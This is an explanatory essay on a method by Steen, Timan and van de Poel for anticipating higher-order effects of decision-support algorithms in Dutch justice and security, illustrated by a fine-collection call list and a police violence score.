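# Anticipating higher-order effects of algorithms in justice and security: the method of Marc Steen, Tjerk Timan and Ibo van de Poel

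## The paper and the ideas it builds on

Police forces, courts and other justice and security agencies use algorithms to help assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which streets burglars may target next, or who should get a phone call about an unpaid fine. Often an official sees the output and then decides what to do. Steen, Timan and van de Poel (2021), in *Responsible innovation, anticipation and responsiveness*, studied this kind of use in the Netherlands. Marc Steen and Tjerk Timan worked at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, and Ibo van de Poel worked in the ethics and philosophy of technology group at Delft University of Technology. The journal *AI and Ethics* published their paper online on 29 May 2021.

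Steen, Timan and van de Poel wanted to know what harm an algorithm can do when the people who build and use it mean well and work carefully. Critics had already written a good deal about systems that spread or worsen injustice, and in February 2020 a Dutch court had stopped the government from using SyRI, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. Steen and his colleagues thought this critical work necessary, but they also thought people could learn from projects done well. They chose two, one at the Dutch fine collection agency and one at the police, described what had gone right, and then asked what could still go wrong. Well-run projects make for a harder test, because if harm can grow out of them, good intentions and care are not enough to rule it out. The harms in the second half of the paper are possibilities the researchers reasoned their way to, not harms they observed, and they say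 they are not predicting what will happen to the two projects.

### Advice and the official who receives it

The paper deals with decision support, in which an official may follow or overrule an algorithm's advice. In the authors' example, a police officer sees a red flag beside a citizen's name and weighs it against his own reading of the situation. Used this way, the algorithm is a tool. At the other extreme is what the authors call an agent, a system that makes decisions with no human involved.

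Steen and colleagues see a continuum between tool and agent, which they illustrate with two imaginary police forces. In one, officers always follow the algorithm's advice. They still formally make the decisions, but the authors wonder whether they have become cogs in a machine. In the other, officers never follow the advice, which makes it hard to say what the algorithm is for. Most real officers do something in between. A system's place on the continuum therefore depends on how officers use it, and nobody can determine it from the specification. The same software can be a tool in one police station and nearly an agent in another, or become more like an agent within a few years.

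*Algorithms and values in justice and security*, a companion paper by Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2020), describes two real cases from the United States. In Allegheny County, call-centre workers in child protection use a tool that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. The workers have some discretion, but once a family's score passes a threshold, an investigation follows unless a supervisor intervenes. The other case concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A man had agreed to plead guilty to a minor theft, and the prosecutor recommended a year in jail followed by supervision. The judge looked at the man's high score and imposed a sentence twice as severe. After one of the program's creators testified on appeal, the judge reduced the sentence and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given a year and six months.

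In Allegheny, an office rule narrowed the workers' discretion. The judge was under no such rule, but the score still influenced his decision. Hayes and colleagues hesitate to say how much autonomy he had lost, though they conclude that he had not actively assessed the algorithm's influence on him. A formal right to overrule the advice is therefore weak evidence that officials use that right.

### Responsible Innovation, and half of it left out

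Steen, Timan and Van de Poel take their approach from Responsible Innovation, a way of developing technology in which the people responsible look ahead and adjust course as they go. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a framework for it with four dimensions. Anticipation is systematic "what if" thinking about the opportunities and problems a technology might create. Responsiveness is the capacity to change a project's shape or direction when values or circumstances call for it. Inclusion means bringing in stakeholders or building a more diverse team, and reflexivity means examining one's own activities, commitments and assumptions.

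Steen and colleagues treat only anticipation and responsiveness. These two belong together because a team needs both some idea of what to look out for and the freedom to act on what it foresees. In a footnote, they explain that they left out the other two, inclusion and reflexivity, mainly for pragmatic reasons. Covering them would have doubled the size of the case studies and required an insider's position, with researchers attending meetings and drawing project members into the research. They could study anticipation and responsiveness from outside, by looking at what the project teams had produced.

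That is a fair reason for a researcher, but it does not apply to an agency using the method on its own system, because the agency already has inside access. The omission also affects which harms are foreseen, since a fine collector and a person in debt will come up with different "what if" questions. *Fostering responsible anticipation in engineering ethics education*, a later paper that builds on the same four dimensions, similarly describes acts of anticipation as "thoroughly normative".

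### The four principles

To judge a system the authors needed a standard, and they took one from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April of that year, after more than 500 comments on a draft. It consists of four principles:

- Respect for human autonomy: people who deal with an AI system keep effective control over their own choices, and the system supports their skills without steering or deceiving them.
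- Prevention of harm: the system neither causes nor worsens harm, and its makers take special care where one side has more power or information, as a government has over a citizen.
- Fairness: in substance, benefits and costs fall justly and nobody suffers unfair bias or stigma; in procedure, people can contest a decision and obtain redress.
- Explicability: people can find out what the system is for and how the process around it works and, as far as possible, get an explanation of decisions that affect them.

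Procedural fairness and explicability depend on much more than the software. An agency could use a simple, unbiased algorithm and still provide neither if a citizen who objects to a decision can't find anyone able to explain or correct it.

The guidelines also contain seven more concrete requirements, for which the expert group published a final self-assessment checklist in July 2020. Steen and colleagues preferred the shorter list of principles and discuss six of the seven requirements under its headings. They leave out privacy and data governance because it would have required detailed legal analysis and because they judged that both agencies already complied with the relevant legislation. The principles can also conflict. The expert group gives the example of predictive policing, which may reduce crime but also endanger individual liberty and privacy.

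### Effects that take time

A system can satisfy all four principles when it is introduced and still cause problems later. To explain how, the authors distinguish first-order from higher-order effects. A first-order effect is a direct effect of using the algorithm, such as a wrong score. A higher-order effect arises over time from feedback between the algorithm, its users, their organisation and society.

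The idea of feedback comes from systems thinking. In a feedback loop, A influences B, and information about the state of B then regulates A's influence. A balancing loop steers towards an equilibrium, as when a thermostat turns the heating off once the room is warm enough. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction, as in a vicious circle. People can often foresee how A will affect B, but they are much worse at foreseeing how a system will behave when many elements act on one another through several loops of both kinds. Even careful designers may therefore deal with the direct effects and miss the indirect ones.

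Predictive policing can create a reinforcing loop of this sort. An algorithm trained on arrest records sends patrols to districts where police have made many arrests. The patrols make new arrests there, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. Hayes and colleagues cite an experiment by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), who compared two sources of data on drug use in Oakland, California. Police data showed arrests concentrated in poor, non-white areas, while a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial product that predicts where crime will occur, its predictions over-represented the same areas as the police data.

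Steen and colleagues illustrate higher-order effects with an anecdote, for which they cite Wikipedia. Under British rule, the story goes, officials in Delhi wanted to get rid of cobras and offered a bounty for each dead one. People killed snakes for the money, as intended, but some then began to breed cobras for the bounty. When the government found out, it ended the scheme. The breeders released their now worthless snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. Steen and colleagues suggest that officials might have anticipated this if their analysis had included supply and demand, and people's motives.

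The tale shows the mechanism clearly, though it proves nothing as history. The scheme relied on a balancing loop, in which bounties reduce the number of snakes and fewer snakes mean fewer bounties to pay. Breeding broke that loop, because the number of dead cobras handed in no longer depended on the number of wild ones.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, generalises the point. The authors phrase it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They connect it with key performance indicators, the figures organisations use to judge their own work, because staff find ways to meet the figures, sometimes at the expense of the goals behind them. An agency that judges its algorithm by one number runs the same risk.

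Overall accuracy is a tempting number, and a poor one, because it lumps together two kinds of error. A false positive is a person wrongly selected or flagged. A false negative is a person wrongly passed over. Hayes and colleagues borrow an example from the data scientist Colleen McCue: a program that has to predict whether a robbery will escalate into assault, and whose only rule is to answer "no". If five robberies in a hundred escalate, the program is right 95 per cent of the time. It produces no false positives at all, it misses every single assault, and it is useless. (In places the 2020 paper uses "false negative" for people wrongly flagged, the reverse of the usual meaning and of the meaning in the 2021 paper.)

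### Which values support which

Much of the 2021 study's thinking about values comes from the companion paper by Hayes and colleagues. They carry out only the conceptual part of value sensitive design, a method that combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations of a technology so that designers can build moral values into it. Drawing on the literature, they discuss seven values that matter for algorithms in justice and security, treating accountability and transparency as a pair, and ask how the values depend on one another. A supporting value helps to realise others. A final value is supported by others but supports none itself, and an intermediary value both supports others and is supported by them.

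| Value | Meaning in the 2020 paper | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Closeness to the truth, in the data and in the output | Supporting |
| Ownership and property | A bundle of rights, such as a vendor's control over its software | Supporting |
| Privacy | A flow of personal information that fits the norms of the setting | Intermediary |
| Fairness and equality | Equal basic liberties for all, with no arbitrary discrimination | Intermediary |
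| Accountability and transparency | The duty to answer for one's part in what happened, and access to the information this requires | Intermediary |
| Autonomy | Intentional action and conscious reflection | Final |

Privacy, for instance, supports autonomy, because people under constant surveillance lose some of their capacity to think and decide for themselves. A failure in one value can also harm another. Inaccurate data that carry a bias can undermine fairness by leading to discrimination.

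The scheme's treatment of autonomy is not quite consistent. The authors call autonomy a final value both for the people an algorithm assesses and for the officials who use it. Yet they also write that officials' autonomy supports accountability, which by their own definition would make it an intermediary value. This matters for decision support because an official who merely passes on a score can do little to account for the decision, which also disadvantages the citizen.

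Hayes and colleagues find no conflicts between the values as concepts. Conflicts appear when someone builds a particular system for a particular setting:

- Transparency conflicts with ownership when a vendor keeps its model secret to protect its investment, as the maker of COMPAS did with the weights in its formula.
- Transparency conflicts with privacy when disclosure would expose personal data.
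- Fairness can conflict with accuracy. The COMPAS questionnaire asks whether a defendant's parents separated, which in the United States can stand in for race. Fairness speaks for dropping the question, and dropping it might make the predictions worse, though nobody knows whether it would in this instance.

Such conflicts depend on the technical solution, so designers can sometimes remove them by finding a different solution, or soften them, for example by letting only auditors inspect a secret model. The authors advise a design team to choose one or two target values, look up what supports or conflicts with them, and then repeat this with another target. A team that gives up privacy for transparency would then see that it was probably also weakening fairness and the autonomy of the people the data describes.

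This map of values does not account for change over time. Steen and colleagues add this in 2021 with an imagined case in which designers carefully balance two values, but the balance later fails because people use the system slightly differently than intended.

The method has three steps, though the authors do not number them. Practitioners first check the system and the process around it against the four principles. They then ask how the system and its use could drift, meaning change gradually without anyone planning it, and how that would affect each principle. Finally, they monitor the system in use and redesign it, or use it differently, when undesirable effects appear. This last step is necessary because anticipation, as the authors admit, "remains notoriously difficult", and some effects appear only after a system has been running for a while.

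## Step one: checking a system against four principles

Steen and colleagues first ask what the agency running a project has done so far to respect each of the four principles, in the software and in the work around it. They did this for two Dutch projects. In Case A, the CJIB, the national fine collection agency, phones people who have not paid a traffic fine. In Case B, the police were developing a score for how likely a person is to behave violently.

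### How a €100 fine grows

Someone who gets a €100 speeding ticket normally has eight weeks to pay. After that, the law raises the fine by half to €150. If the person has still not paid four weeks later, the fine doubles to €300. *Casestudy Overheidsincasso bij verkeersboetes*, a 2020 Utrecht University study of the same project by Boekema and Heeger, explains that the CJIB can then take the money from the person's bank account and, if that fails, send a bailiff, whose costs the debtor also has to pay. In extreme cases, the state can seize a car or lock someone up for at most seven days.

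In its 2026 position paper on traffic fines and mounting debts, *(Verkeers)boetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen*, the CJIB estimates that 85 per cent of people pay before any surcharge. But it sends out about eight million traffic fines a year, so it still sends some 1.2 million first reminders and 600,000 second ones.

The CJIB considers a case for a phone call only after the deadline in the second reminder has passed. By then the €100 has already become €300, so a call can spare someone the bailiff's costs but not the surcharges.

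The law sets those surcharges, and the CJIB wants politicians to lower them. It suggests using the system for criminal fines as a model, with a first surcharge of €20 and a second of 20 per cent of the outstanding amount. A €100 fine would then grow to €120 and then to €144. Since June 2025 the agency has also been able to waive surcharges in specific situations. A reviewer who applies the principle of preventing harm but takes the law as given will credit the algorithm with reducing harm, and may not notice that most of the harm comes from the rules the algorithm helps to enforce.

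### What the tree predicts

The CJIB cannot phone everyone. During the pilot, its staff had about 2,000 contacts a month, or 24,000 a year, compared with 600,000 second reminders. An algorithm therefore draws up a list of people to call.

The algorithm is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. After five questions, it estimates the chance that the person will pay. The tree uses fewer than ten variables, all about traffic fines and how the person has paid them. Important ones are the size of the current fine, the total the person owes in traffic fines, and whether they paid another fine through a bailiff in the past year. How the offence was detected also matters, as people are more likely to pay when a camera caught their number plate than when an officer stopped them.

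To build the tree, the CJIB took fines it had passed to bailiffs in the first half of 2013 and checked the outcome of each case three years later. A case counted as a success if the bailiff's involvement had settled it, for instance because the person had paid or agreed to pay in instalments. The tree therefore estimates the chance that a bailiff could recover the money for a new fine, and if that chance is high, the person goes on the list.

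The CJIB assumes a link between two different questions, whether a bailiff could recover the money and whether a person needs help. If a bailiff could get the money, the person presumably has it or could pay it off over time. Yet this person has let two reminders go by and has made no arrangement, so something other than poverty may be in the way, such as chaotic paperwork. This reasoning draws on a 2017 report in which the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an advisory body, argued that many people know what they should do and still fail to do it, especially under stress from a divorce, a lost job or debts. In the Dutch cabinet's *Reactie op de casestudy’s*, its reply to the Utrecht research, ministers confirmed what the tree predicts and likewise reasoned that a person from whom a bailiff could collect may need a push from outside.

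That is plausible for somebody with a salary and a pile of unopened letters. But a bailiff can also collect from people who have money and simply refuse to pay, and the tree's target does not separate the two groups. For people without money the assumption works out worse. Three invented debtors show the difference:

| Debtor | Could a bailiff recover the money? | Advice of an accurate tree | Would a call help? |
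|---|---|---|---|
| Has a salary, leaves letters unopened | Yes | Call | Yes |
| Has savings, refuses to pay | Yes | Call | Probably not |
| Cannot pay, even in instalments | No | No call | Perhaps, as a route to debt support |

In the last row, the tree is right by its own standard, because it predicted that a bailiff would fail and one would have. Anyone who tests the tree against bailiffs' results will record a correct "no call".

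Steen and colleagues instead define a false negative as someone who gets no call but needed a reminder or a payment arrangement. They report that the CJIB worries more about these people than about false positives, which mostly waste staff time. The agency also examines cases that the tree did not select, to find out which were errors. If staff judge this by whether a bailiff got the money, the poorest people will never appear among the errors.

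The other descriptions of the project make this hard to spot. Steen and his colleagues describe the output as a list of people who would probably be willing to pay and whom a reminder or payment arrangement could help. In the national Algorithm Register's *Telephone Collection (Wahv)* entry, the CJIB says the tree predicts for whom a phone conversation is likely to be the right approach. Unless the agency changed the target after the pilot, the prediction is about bailiffs, and the entry describes what the agency hopes to achieve with it.

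There is a case for the CJIB's choice, because the agency has a legal duty to collect fines, has a limited number of callers, and cannot get money by phoning people who have none. But when staff find during a call that a person has debt problems, the CJIB passes the name to the municipality, which can offer support. People who cannot pay probably need that support most. If the aim is to help, the CJIB would need to predict the effect of a call. It could estimate this by phoning a random sample of people with unpaid fines and comparing them with similar people whom it did not phone.

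### Callers, complaints and the people left off the list

Steen and colleagues focus their discussion of human autonomy on the staff who make the calls. They found that callers are allowed to ignore the list and can add information about a case. Their training also taught them to leave room for debt relief in the conversation. Boekema and Heeger add that the CJIB does not judge callers by the number of calls they make, which gives them one less reason to work through the list mechanically.

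This is a better arrangement than the threshold rule in Allegheny County. Still, in the Utrecht researchers' examples, workers decide against a call for practical reasons: the person has since paid or has already rung the agency. In these cases staff are using new information, so it remains unclear whether anyone ever disagrees with the tree. The workers' discretion is also one-sided, since they can skip a name on the list but never see the people the tree left off.

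Citizens have autonomy too, but the 2021 paper mentions it only in saying that the project is meant to help people stay financially independent. Boekema and Heeger point out that some people may resent an unrequested call from the government as an intrusion into their private lives.

Steen and his colleagues conclude that the algorithm is legally fair, since the list changes nobody's legal position. The fine remains due, collection continues in the meantime, and people who get no call can ring the CJIB to make the same arrangements. But they wonder whether the public will one day regard the calls as an essential service, in which case missing out would matter more.

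Being able to call the agency is a weak safeguard, because the project exists for people who do not manage to do that. The CJIB wrote in 2026 that it can do a lot for people who get in touch, but that debts can rise quickly for those who do not answer its letters. Boekema and Heeger distinguish formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, from material equality, which may require extra help for people at a disadvantage. The calls could increase material equality, but how much depends on whether the tree identifies the most disadvantaged people, and its target gives reason to doubt that it does.

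Complaining is difficult as well. A phone call has no legal effect, so under Dutch administrative law citizens cannot formally object to getting or not getting one. They can go to the civil courts, or complain to the ministry and then to the National Ombudsman, who judges whether the government behaved properly but cannot force it to act. According to Steen and colleagues, the CJIB was looking for a way to allow legal objections before it introduced the system. When Boekema and Heeger wrote, the agency had received one complaint about the calls. That is mildly reassuring about the people it phoned, but not about the others, who had no way of knowing that a decision tree had been used to exclude them.

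### Opaque models and changing models

The CJIB chose a decision tree partly because its staff can explain one. Steen and colleagues contrast the tree with a random forest, a more complex method, but their account needs correcting. They describe a random forest as a combination of "multiple regression analyses" and write that complex algorithms of this type can change over time and are therefore less transparent.

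A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often hundreds of them. For each tree, the software draws a random sample of the training cases, and at every split it uses only a random selection of the variables. To classify a new case, it takes a majority vote of the trees or averages their estimates. The trees make partly different mistakes, so together they usually predict better than a single tree and, as Steen and his colleagues rightly say, depend less on quirks in the training data. But nobody can follow a person's case through hundreds of trees and give a short reason for the result.

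Whether a model is opaque is separate from whether it changes over time. A trained random forest or a single decision tree treats the same case in the same way until someone retrains or replaces it. The CJIB refreshes its tree's training data when necessary, which brings a risk of self-reinforcement that the agency says it took into account. An agency can therefore have an opaque forest that stays fixed or a readable tree that changes every year. It has reason to choose a simpler model over an opaque one, and to keep every old version of any model it changes, so that a person who complains in the autumn can find out which questions the tree contained in the spring.

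It is uncertain whether the CJIB gave up any accuracy to get a readable model. Steen and his colleagues write that complex algorithms can perform better, which is true in general. But in January 2020 the CJIB told Boekema and Heeger that its tree performed well compared with methods such as a random forest and was much easier to explain. Boekema and Heeger give no figures, so the tree could still be slightly less accurate. A large difference would be surprising, because the tree has few variables and they have strong, stable links with payment (people pay small amounts sooner than large ones), so a random forest would have little more to learn from them.

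Even so, the CJIB was considering a random forest that it would evaluate and update every six months. The CJIB would need a clear gain to justify using a random forest. The Dutch cabinet points to government guidelines under which public bodies should not, in principle, use algorithms that are too complex to explain.

People also need access to a model to be able to check it, however readable it is. The CJIB had put a general description of the project online but had not published the tree at the time of the Utrecht research. Citizens could learn about the calls but could not check which question had kept them off the list.

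### A police score for violent behaviour

For the instrument in Case B, which Steen and colleagues do not name, experts listed terms that they associated with violent behaviour, such as "confused", "crisis", "psychotic" and "alcohol". An algorithm searches for these terms in five years of police reports connected with a particular person, including the notes that officers typed in their own words, and turns the result into a score. A second group of experts tested the instrument, and the developers could then adjust the weight of each term. The police chose not to let machine learning extend the list.

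They had two uses in mind. In "slow" use, staff would study violence as a phenomenon or prepare briefings at the station. In "fast" use, colleagues at a Real-Time Intelligence Centre (RTIC) would look at the score and other sources and advise officers on their way to an incident. For the time being, the police planned only slow use.

The explicit list is a sound choice for explicability. A critic can see that "confused" is on it and object that confused people are not necessarily violent, whereas it would be hard to trace the influence of any one word in a deep learning model. But the list may still predict badly. Steen and his colleagues report that experts evaluated the algorithm, but they give no error rates or comparison with what the scored people later did. The makers of Case A's tree could at least measure its errors. Steen and his colleagues also do not explain what happens when "psychotic"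 describes a victim, or when an officer notes that a man had drunk no alcohol.

The intended benefit is that officers who know about a risk of violence can approach a person suitably. Steen and his colleagues add that ignoring information the police already hold could itself cause harm. That argument is fair if the scores are good, but if they are poor, officers will arrive on their guard at the door of someone harmless, and their tension can make that person tense too.

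RTIC staff are the main safeguard for human autonomy in fast use. They interpret the score and advise the officers, who combine this advice with what they see in front of them. Steen and his colleagues think this division of labour reduces the risk of misuse, since RTIC staff can reflect on the output and officers do not have to deal with the algorithm. But unless RTIC staff pass on the grounds for a warning, an officer cannot tell whether it is based on a stabbing last month or on old reports that mention alcohol, and so cannot judge how seriously to take it. RTIC staff also have little time to reflect when a patrol car is already on its way.

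For fairness, the developers relied on CRISP-DM, a standard procedure for data projects. A team starts by understanding the problem and the data, then builds, evaluates and delivers a model, and can repeat the cycle. Steen and his colleagues value the procedure because it allows feedback about incorrect or unfair results. In *Datagedreven politiewerk* (2023), den Hengst and Wijsman, two employees of the Dutch police, point out that it stops when the team delivers its product and leaves out the effects of what decision-makers then do with it. With a violence score, much of the possible unfairness lies in how officers treat people. The police would need another way to get reports from the street back to the developers.

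The system was still experimental, and the biggest question the police had not yet settled was how a citizen could contest a score, question a decision based on it or obtain redress. Existing law helps a little. As den Hengst and Wijsman explain, the Dutch Police Data Act lets people see the data that the police hold on them and request correction or deletion. Someone could use this to have a mistake in a report corrected. It is less useful when every report is accurate but the score is still misleading, because the dispute is then about the choice of words and their weights. A person would also have to know that a score existed, and an officer who never saw it could not tell them.

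### The choice of cases and sources

Steen and colleagues conclude that both projects "by and large" follow the four principles. To some extent they had selected for that result, because they looked for projects whose staff served a common good and worked carefully, criteria they admit are informal. They chose Dutch projects for practical reasons. They present the two pilots as "revelatory cases", a research methodology term for cases that let researchers observe something they previously could not. That justifies studying the pilots closely, but it doesn't indicate how many other agencies would pass the same check.

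They interviewed people involved in the projects and used internal and public documents. They do not state how many people they interviewed, and they mention no interviews with citizens who had a fine or a score. Boekema and Heeger did not interview debtors either, but they did interview a lawyer with many clients in debt and the director of an institute that advises struggling entrepreneurs. Their remark that people generally appreciated the calls comes from an interview with the CJIB, and they state that they did not evaluate whether the pilot achieved its aims. Neither study, then, measured whether the calls kept anyone out of debt.

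Steen and his colleagues acknowledge several limits. The algorithms were relatively simple, and the researchers could assume that the civil servants meant well. Their findings might have been quite different at a company seeking short-term profit. Both projects were at an early stage, so the researchers mainly saw effects close to the design and thought it too soon to discuss procedural fairness in full.

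Leaving out privacy weakened the analysis of Case A. Steen and his colleagues called it "noteworthy and commendable" that the CJIB's algorithm used only the agency's own data. The prediction did use only that data, but the calls also required phone numbers. The CJIB did not have one for everyone, so it bought some from a private company. To get a number, it had to give the company personal data. Boekema and Heeger note that the company could infer from such a request that the person had been in trouble with the authorities. It could then misuse that knowledge, for instance by selling it. The CJIB told Boekema and Heeger that it had made agreements with the company to address this risk, but they did not assess those agreements.

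## Step two: asking how a system could drift

To explore drift, Steen and colleagues imagine how a system, or the way people use it, might stop meeting each of the four principles. Their scenarios draw on the fine collection and police projects, but they are not findings about either one.

### Autonomy

The questions about autonomy build on a diagram that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman published in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He was arguing against a list of ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At the bottom the computer offers no help, and at the top it decides everything and ignores the human, so moving up the list costs people control. Shneiderman thinks designers can often avoid that trade. A surgical robot, for instance, automates a great deal and also lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. He therefore gives automation and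 human control an axis each, which produces four corners:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano, bicycle | Surgical robot |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman usually recommends the corner where both are high, especially for complex tasks that people do not fully understand. The other corners are useful too. An airbag, for example, has to open before anyone could decide to open it. But he sees danger at the extremes. The designers of an automatic control system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots got no training in overriding it. At the other extreme, people with too much control can make deadly mistakes that a simple safeguard would prevent, such as driving drunk.

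Steen and colleagues place good decision support in the "high, high" corner and ask how it could drift away from there:

- Excessive automation: the agency hands over so many tasks that staff can no longer monitor the system, or it hands over tasks that need human judgement.
- Too little human control: staff get used to following the advice and click "okay" without thinking.
- Excessive human control: staff have to micro-manage the system.
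- Too little automation: staff do so much routine work that they lose concentration and make mistakes.

Steen, Timan and Van de Poel give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands the wheel to a driver who is busy with something else, and they class it as excessive human control. It fits better under excessive automation, since the driver is unprepared only because the car has left him nothing to do. A police employee who has approved violence scores for two years is similarly unprepared when a bad score comes along.

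Routine approval is hard to notice because the software and the job descriptions stay the same. An agency could count how often staff overrule the advice, but a low number may mean that staff have stopped thinking, that the advice is very good, or that it matches what they would have done anyway. To find out which, the agency could ask staff to write down their own judgement in a sample of cases before they see the advice.

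The time available also affects human control. Shneiderman points out that in fields such as medicine and law, decision makers may have time to think about a recommendation or consult a colleague. If the police moved the violence score from "slow" to "fast" use, staff would lose most of that time and some human control, even if nobody changed the algorithm.

Steen and colleagues also worry about tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't easily put into a database. An organisation that has paid for an expensive system will want to use it, and may gradually come to value the system's data above its staff's skills. This could become a reinforcing loop, although they do not describe it as one. Staff who practise their judgement less get worse at it, which gives the organisation another reason to rely on the system. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a restatement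 of Shneiderman's framework, therefore asks designers to consider where human learning matters most.

### What Dutch police do with algorithmic advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether Dutch police officers have this bias or are more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing view.

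They gave 124 officers an online task with up to three cases: a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places where the officer could help seal off the area. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place police intuition would favour. They then varied at random whether the advice agreed with that intuition and whether it came with a short explanation. This produced 294 responses, with the following average trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7:

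| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against police intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with police intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Agreement with officers' intuition had a statistically significant effect on their trust in the advice, but explanations did not. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following it by about 28 per cent, though that estimate is imprecise.

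Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly and only trust advice that confirms what they already thought. The "only" is too strong, because officers still rated their trust in contrary advice at nearly 5 out of 7. The experiment is reassuring about blind trust only when officers first use a system, because these officers had no long experience of good advice that might have made them careless. The researchers note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields that have used highly reliable systems for a long time, and they call for research on repeated use. They also note that officers will not correct an algorithm's error if they share the bias behind it.

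Researchers have observed drift over a longer period at the Dutch police, though towards more human control. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* is a 31-month ethnographic study of the introduction of a learning algorithm that predicted crime incidents. Intelligence officers were assigned to translate its predictions for police managers. At first they only passed the predictions on, then they began to interpret them, and eventually they chose what to pass on. When they concluded that they could never understand how the algorithm reached its results, they replaced its predictions with their own judgement.

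On Shneiderman's diagram, the work had moved towards less automation. Managers would have had trouble noticing this because they depended on the same officers to tell them what the algorithm had predicted. RTIC staff would have a similar role in fast use of the violence score, but they could inspect its word list and weights, so they have less reason to give up on understanding it.

### Harm

To anticipate harm, Steen and colleagues would have an agency first compare using the algorithm with not using it, since not using it may do more harm. The agency then draws up an error matrix, which counts the people the algorithm correctly selected, wrongly selected (false positives), correctly passed over and wrongly passed over (false negatives). To see how the system could drift, the agency asks how these four numbers will change as people adjust it. Many adjustments reduce one kind of error but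 increase the other. If an agency acts only on scores above a threshold and raises that threshold, it will get fewer false positives and more false negatives, unless the scores become more accurate.

Steen and colleagues imagine two ways the system could drift. In the first, the agency drifts towards false negatives because doing nothing takes few resources and nobody reports on the people it missed. They introduce the second as a drift towards false positives. But they then argue that false positives lead to action that takes a lot of resources, so the organisation will try to reduce them and may get more false negatives, as in the first scenario.

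For the police, the opposite drift is at least as plausible. If officers walk unprepared into a violent situation and someone gets hurt, people will ask why the system gave no warning, and there may be an inquiry. If officers are needlessly wary of a harmless person, probably nobody will record it as an error. A force under that pressure would lower the threshold or give more weight to words such as "crisis". To predict the direction of drift, an agency should ask who notices each kind of error and who is harmed by it. At the fine collection agency, staff notice a wasted call, but the person who needed a call that was never made suffers the harm. With a violence score, the force is blamed for a missed warning, while most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the citizen.

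Staff may also drift towards the easiest cases, which Steen and colleagues call "low hanging fruits". The CJIB sorts people who owe fines by their willingness and ability to pay. Those who are very willing and very able hardly need help, but calls to them will look successful. If the agency concentrates on them because that is "what works best", others will miss out. The CJIB's tree already favours easier cases, because it selects people from whom a bailiff could probably collect.

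### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 people a year have unpaid fines and 300 of them need a phone call. All the figures in this example are invented. In year one, the agency calls 400 people, 200 of whom need it. Managers think too many of the calls waste time, so in year two they set a stricter threshold. The agency now makes 250 calls, and 150 of them go to people who need one.

| | Year one | Year two |
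|---|---|---|
| Calls | 400 | 250 |
| Useful calls | 200 | 150 |
| Unnecessary calls (false positives) | 200 | 100 |
| People in need who got no call (false negatives) | 100 | 150 |
| Useful calls as a share of all calls | 50% | 60% |
| Share of people in need whom the agency reached | 67% | 50% |

A manager who looks at the share of useful calls will see an improvement. Overall accuracy also rises, from 70 to 75 per cent, because the agency makes 100 fewer unnecessary calls and misses only 50 more people. But the agency now reaches only half of the people it set out to help. The manager can't see this in the call records, because they contain nothing about the people the agency did not phone.

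The agency could find out by phoning a random sample of the people who are not on the list. In year two there are 750 of them, and one in five, or 150, need a call. If staff phone 150 of the 750 at random, they should find about 30 who need help. The agency can then estimate that it missed about a fifth of the 750, or roughly 100 to 200 people, allowing for chance. The check takes 150 calls, the same number that the stricter threshold saved, and about 30 more people get help.

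However, the range for year two is wide, and the 100 people the agency missed in year one are at the bottom of it. This one check therefore shows a serious problem but does not prove that it got worse. Even if the agency ran the same check in both years, a rise of 50 would be no larger than the margin of error. To detect a rise of that size, the agency would need bigger samples or several years of them. Some people also won't answer the phone, and if they are the ones in most trouble, the agency will underestimate how many it missed.

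### Harm without a feedback loop

Steen and colleagues also list the harm that may arise when organisations combine data from different domains, as when an insurer collects data about its customers' lifestyles. This hardly fits their own definition of a higher-order effect, because the harm follows from a decision to combine the data and involves no feedback loop. An agency should still ask about it, and it is easier to foresee than the other effects they list. The CJIB was exploring the use of outside data when Steen and colleagues praised it for using only its own.

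The use of data can also widen gradually, without any such decision. Utrecht University's *How the Dutch police aim to use algorithms responsibly* describes research by Isabelle Donatz-Fest on MONOcam, a police camera system for catching drivers who hold a phone. A detective noticed that a car involved in a firearms incident had also received a fine through MONOcam, and asked a traffic officer for the photo to see whether the driver was a man or a woman. Sharing the photo could help solve a serious crime, but it would also mean using it for something other than its original purpose. Donatz-Fest says that people had set everything up by the book, but that the values were then "renegotiated with every use". One such request may well be reasonable, but after enough of them the police would be using MONOcam as an investigative tool without anyone having decided that they should.

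### Fairness

Steen and colleagues name four sources of unfairness:

- The data: if they describe an unfair situation, an algorithm trained on them is likely to repeat it.
- The algorithm: it can work unfairly, whether or not anyone intended this.
- The process: officials may use the output in a way that gives people no fair chance to respond.
- The feedback: information about results may fail to reach the people who could correct the system.

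Officials can treat people unfairly even if the algorithm is sound. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found that decision makers were more likely to trust algorithmic advice when it fitted existing stereotypes. Officers might, for example, follow a warning about one group and ignore the same warning about another.

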